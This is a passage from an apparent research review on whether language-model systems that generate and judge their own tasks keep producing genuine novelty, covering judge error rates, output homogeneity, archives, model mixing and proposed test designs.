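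A small error rate in the novelty judge can make a system that has stopped producing new tasks look as if it is still producing them. If a generator only rewords old tasks, and the judge accepts 5% of the rewordings as new, then 10,000 more proposals will add about 500 tasks to the archive, and the count will climb in a nearly straight line. At the end of Automated Capability Discovery's run, 20% of proposals were still passing the novelty filter, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often its judge accepts a reworded task as new.

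### The circularity objection

In most of these systems, similar language models propose and judge the tasks. If both learned from much the same text, they may miss the same repetitions and favour the same ideas, so the judge's approval adds little information.

Using models from different companies only partly solves this problem. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared different models' answers to the same open-ended requests and found average similarities of 71% to 82%. They also collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers, and found that language model judges matched people less well when the answers were similar in quality but divided human taste. People often disagree in this way about whether a task is interesting. The choice of judge also matters. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) found that models had stable but differing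 biases when they assessed the behaviour of agents, including their own.

Faldor and colleagues reply that models are often better at evaluating something than at producing it. This is plausible in many cases, since checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one, and noticing that a task repeats another in the same prompt is easier than inventing a new one. The claim is less plausible for judging whether a task will become a stepping stone, which may take as much insight as inventing the task.

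The reply also doesn't address a selection effect. Because the generator has instructions to avoid repeats, it will tend to leave out the ones it can recognize. The repeats that remain are disproportionately ones that a similar model would also miss. A judge could therefore do well on ordinary pairs of tasks and still do badly on the pairs the generator produces.

If the judge also decides which tasks survive, its approval is no longer independent evidence of success, though this can be a good way to run a search. ANNECS-OMNI has the same problem. Hughes and colleagues call such a judge a proxy observer, because it sits inside the system and guides it on behalf of the real observer outside. They also require the observer's measure of error to be fixed without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore what the system produces and call it open-ended because of the observer's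 own inventions.

### Do language models repeat themselves?

Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots and sampled 50 answers per request from each of 25 models. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random from the whole collection. The 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two main clusters, one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Answers to the same request are bound to share a topic, so the comparison with random pairs exaggerates the repetition. Unlike a generator with an archive, the models also had no record of their earlier answers.

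Models that choose their own tasks also tend to choose familiar ones. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, set itself tasks over repeated runs. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers, all stock programming exercises. It sometimes repeated a task because it had not noted that it was done. The researchers describe these behaviours but give no counts.

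Szeider used stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and gave them no task. Each of the six models had three runs of ten cycles, with a memory that lasted between cycles. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 started projects in all six of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 made its own nature the subject in all three of its runs. The other three models varied. The type of activity recurred, but the work could still develop within a run. In one run, o3 moved from ant colonies to a new variant of an ant-inspired search algorithm, wrote a simulation to test it, and found bugs in its own code. The settings kept randomness low, which made similar runs more likely.

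Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) ran a much larger study, *Read and Ignore*, with ten mostly small or older models. They gave agents the files of an imaginary public service, such as a city's budget round or a hospital's staffing plan, in 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. Agents spent 27.3% of all turns rereading files they had already read. Under open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want", only 18.7% of runs produced a document or a self-chosen task. The files changed only when the agent changed them, and nobody had asked for anything new, so the results are evidence of what the models do unprompted, not of what they could invent on request. Counting output can also mislead. Apertus-8B was the most productive model and produced something in 90% of its open-ended runs, but in most of the runs where it wrote a file, it wrote only boilerplate.

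Agents with a clear goal also narrow their search. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), agents worked on machine-learning problems, and trying new strategies fell from about 75% of their behaviour early in a run to about 25% by the end, while tuning settings rose from about 15% to over 50%. The agents narrowed their search faster than people did. Some narrowing makes sense when there is a score to maximize, so this result is weaker evidence about searches without a final goal.

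### Archives that reject and archives that suggest

A record of past work helps most clearly when the system uses it to discourage repeats. R-Diverse, by Li and colleagues, adds a memory of all earlier questions to R-Zero and penalizes new questions whose programs resemble old ones. The share of duplicates fell from 59% with R-Zero to 53% with R-Diverse.

Greater variety went with better learning. With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and dropped to 42.9 after five, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. R-Diverse reached 52.6 after five rounds, and 49.9 without the memory penalty. With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's score fell much less, from 54.7 to 53.1. In *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026), a language model designs neural networks and learns from the designs that pass its filters. Without the novelty filter,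 near-duplicates accumulated in the training data, although the networks remained acceptably accurate.

An archive can also make a model less inventive. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B wrote instructions for turning a passage into training data, so that it could later answer questions about the passage from memory. One version of the prompt included the two best and two worst instructions so far.

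| | Similarity of instructions, first round | Similarity, last round | Best accuracy on new passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No archive | 0.79 | about 0.92 | 28.7% |
| Archive | 0.81 | 0.98 | 45.1% |

The archive improved accuracy but also sped up the loss of variety. People had written its two best entries, and the model never beat them, so every prompt included the same two examples to imitate. Cheong and colleagues conclude that an archive may need explicit pressure towards novelty. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in research on retrieval, where better-matched source material often makes a model's output less diverse. OMNI-EPIC runs this risk by using similar tasks as examples, though it also prompts the model for something new.

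### Mixing models

Mixing models increases diversity modestly but fairly consistently. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) studied ideas for products that students could buy for under $50. Sets of ideas from language models were less diverse than sets from people, although newer models did better than older ones. Pooling ideas from several companies' models increased diversity, as did giving the model varied personas or design constraints. This fits Jiang and colleagues' figures, in which answers from different models were very similar, but usually a little less so than answers from the same model. Both studies measure diversity by the distance between texts, so neither rules out the car-park problem.

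Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied models that train on their own output. They divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each of ten rounds, the copies trained, wrote new text, and received an equal share of the shuffled results for the next round. A single model was best at predicting human-written text over the first two or three rounds, but the group of four had the best average over all ten. In a 20-round test, the ideal number of models kept growing. Because each group used the same total amount of text and computation, the experiment separates the benefit of diversity from that of extra resources. However, it measures accuracy, not invention, and the models were tiny by current standards.

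### What a convincing test would need

Hodel and West would have picked the wrong system if they had stopped after two rounds. Convincing evidence would need several runs that continue far beyond the point where earlier systems stalled. Researchers should report how many new tasks appear in each stretch of a run, because a running total can never fall and so hides a slowdown. Even then, the result would hold only for the length of the runs. Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition concerns future products, so no finite record can confirm it.

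The judge should have no influence on which tasks survive. *TerraLingua* (2026), which simulates a society of language-model agents, uses an "AI Anthropologist", a language model that analyses the records without affecting the simulation. This prevents the agents from adapting to the judge, but they may still share its blind spots because both are language models. People, or at least a varied panel of models, would be a stronger check.

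Researchers could measure how often the judge accepts repeats as new by planting disguised repeats among the tasks. If the judge accepts 20% of a system's proposals and also 20% of the planted repeats, there is no evidence that the system is still producing anything new.

*TerraLingua* also objects to fixed measures, arguing that an open-ended system produces kinds of novelty that nobody listed in advance. This seems to conflict with Hughes and colleagues, who require a measure to be fixed beforehand. One way to satisfy both is to fix the judges and the procedure, and let the judges identify what is different about each task.

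A more direct test would apply the definition. Observers could study the first 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tasks and then try to tell real later tasks from decoys. If the system is open-ended, observers who saw only 100 tasks should do worse the later the real tasks come, and observers who saw more should do better on the same tasks.

The controls need as much computation as the full system, including what it uses to train agents and judge tasks. The simplest control would use all of it to ask the same model for more tasks, discarding repeats. This could be hard to beat, since Terwiesch and colleagues found that a model's ideas covered steadily more of the range of possible products as their number rose from 100 to 1,000, almost matching people's ideas, with no sign of levelling off. A second control would keep the archive but withhold the agents' results from the generator, and a third would divide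 the work among several different models. If the full system kept inventing new tasks for longer than all three, that would be due to the open-ended loop and not just the number of attempts.
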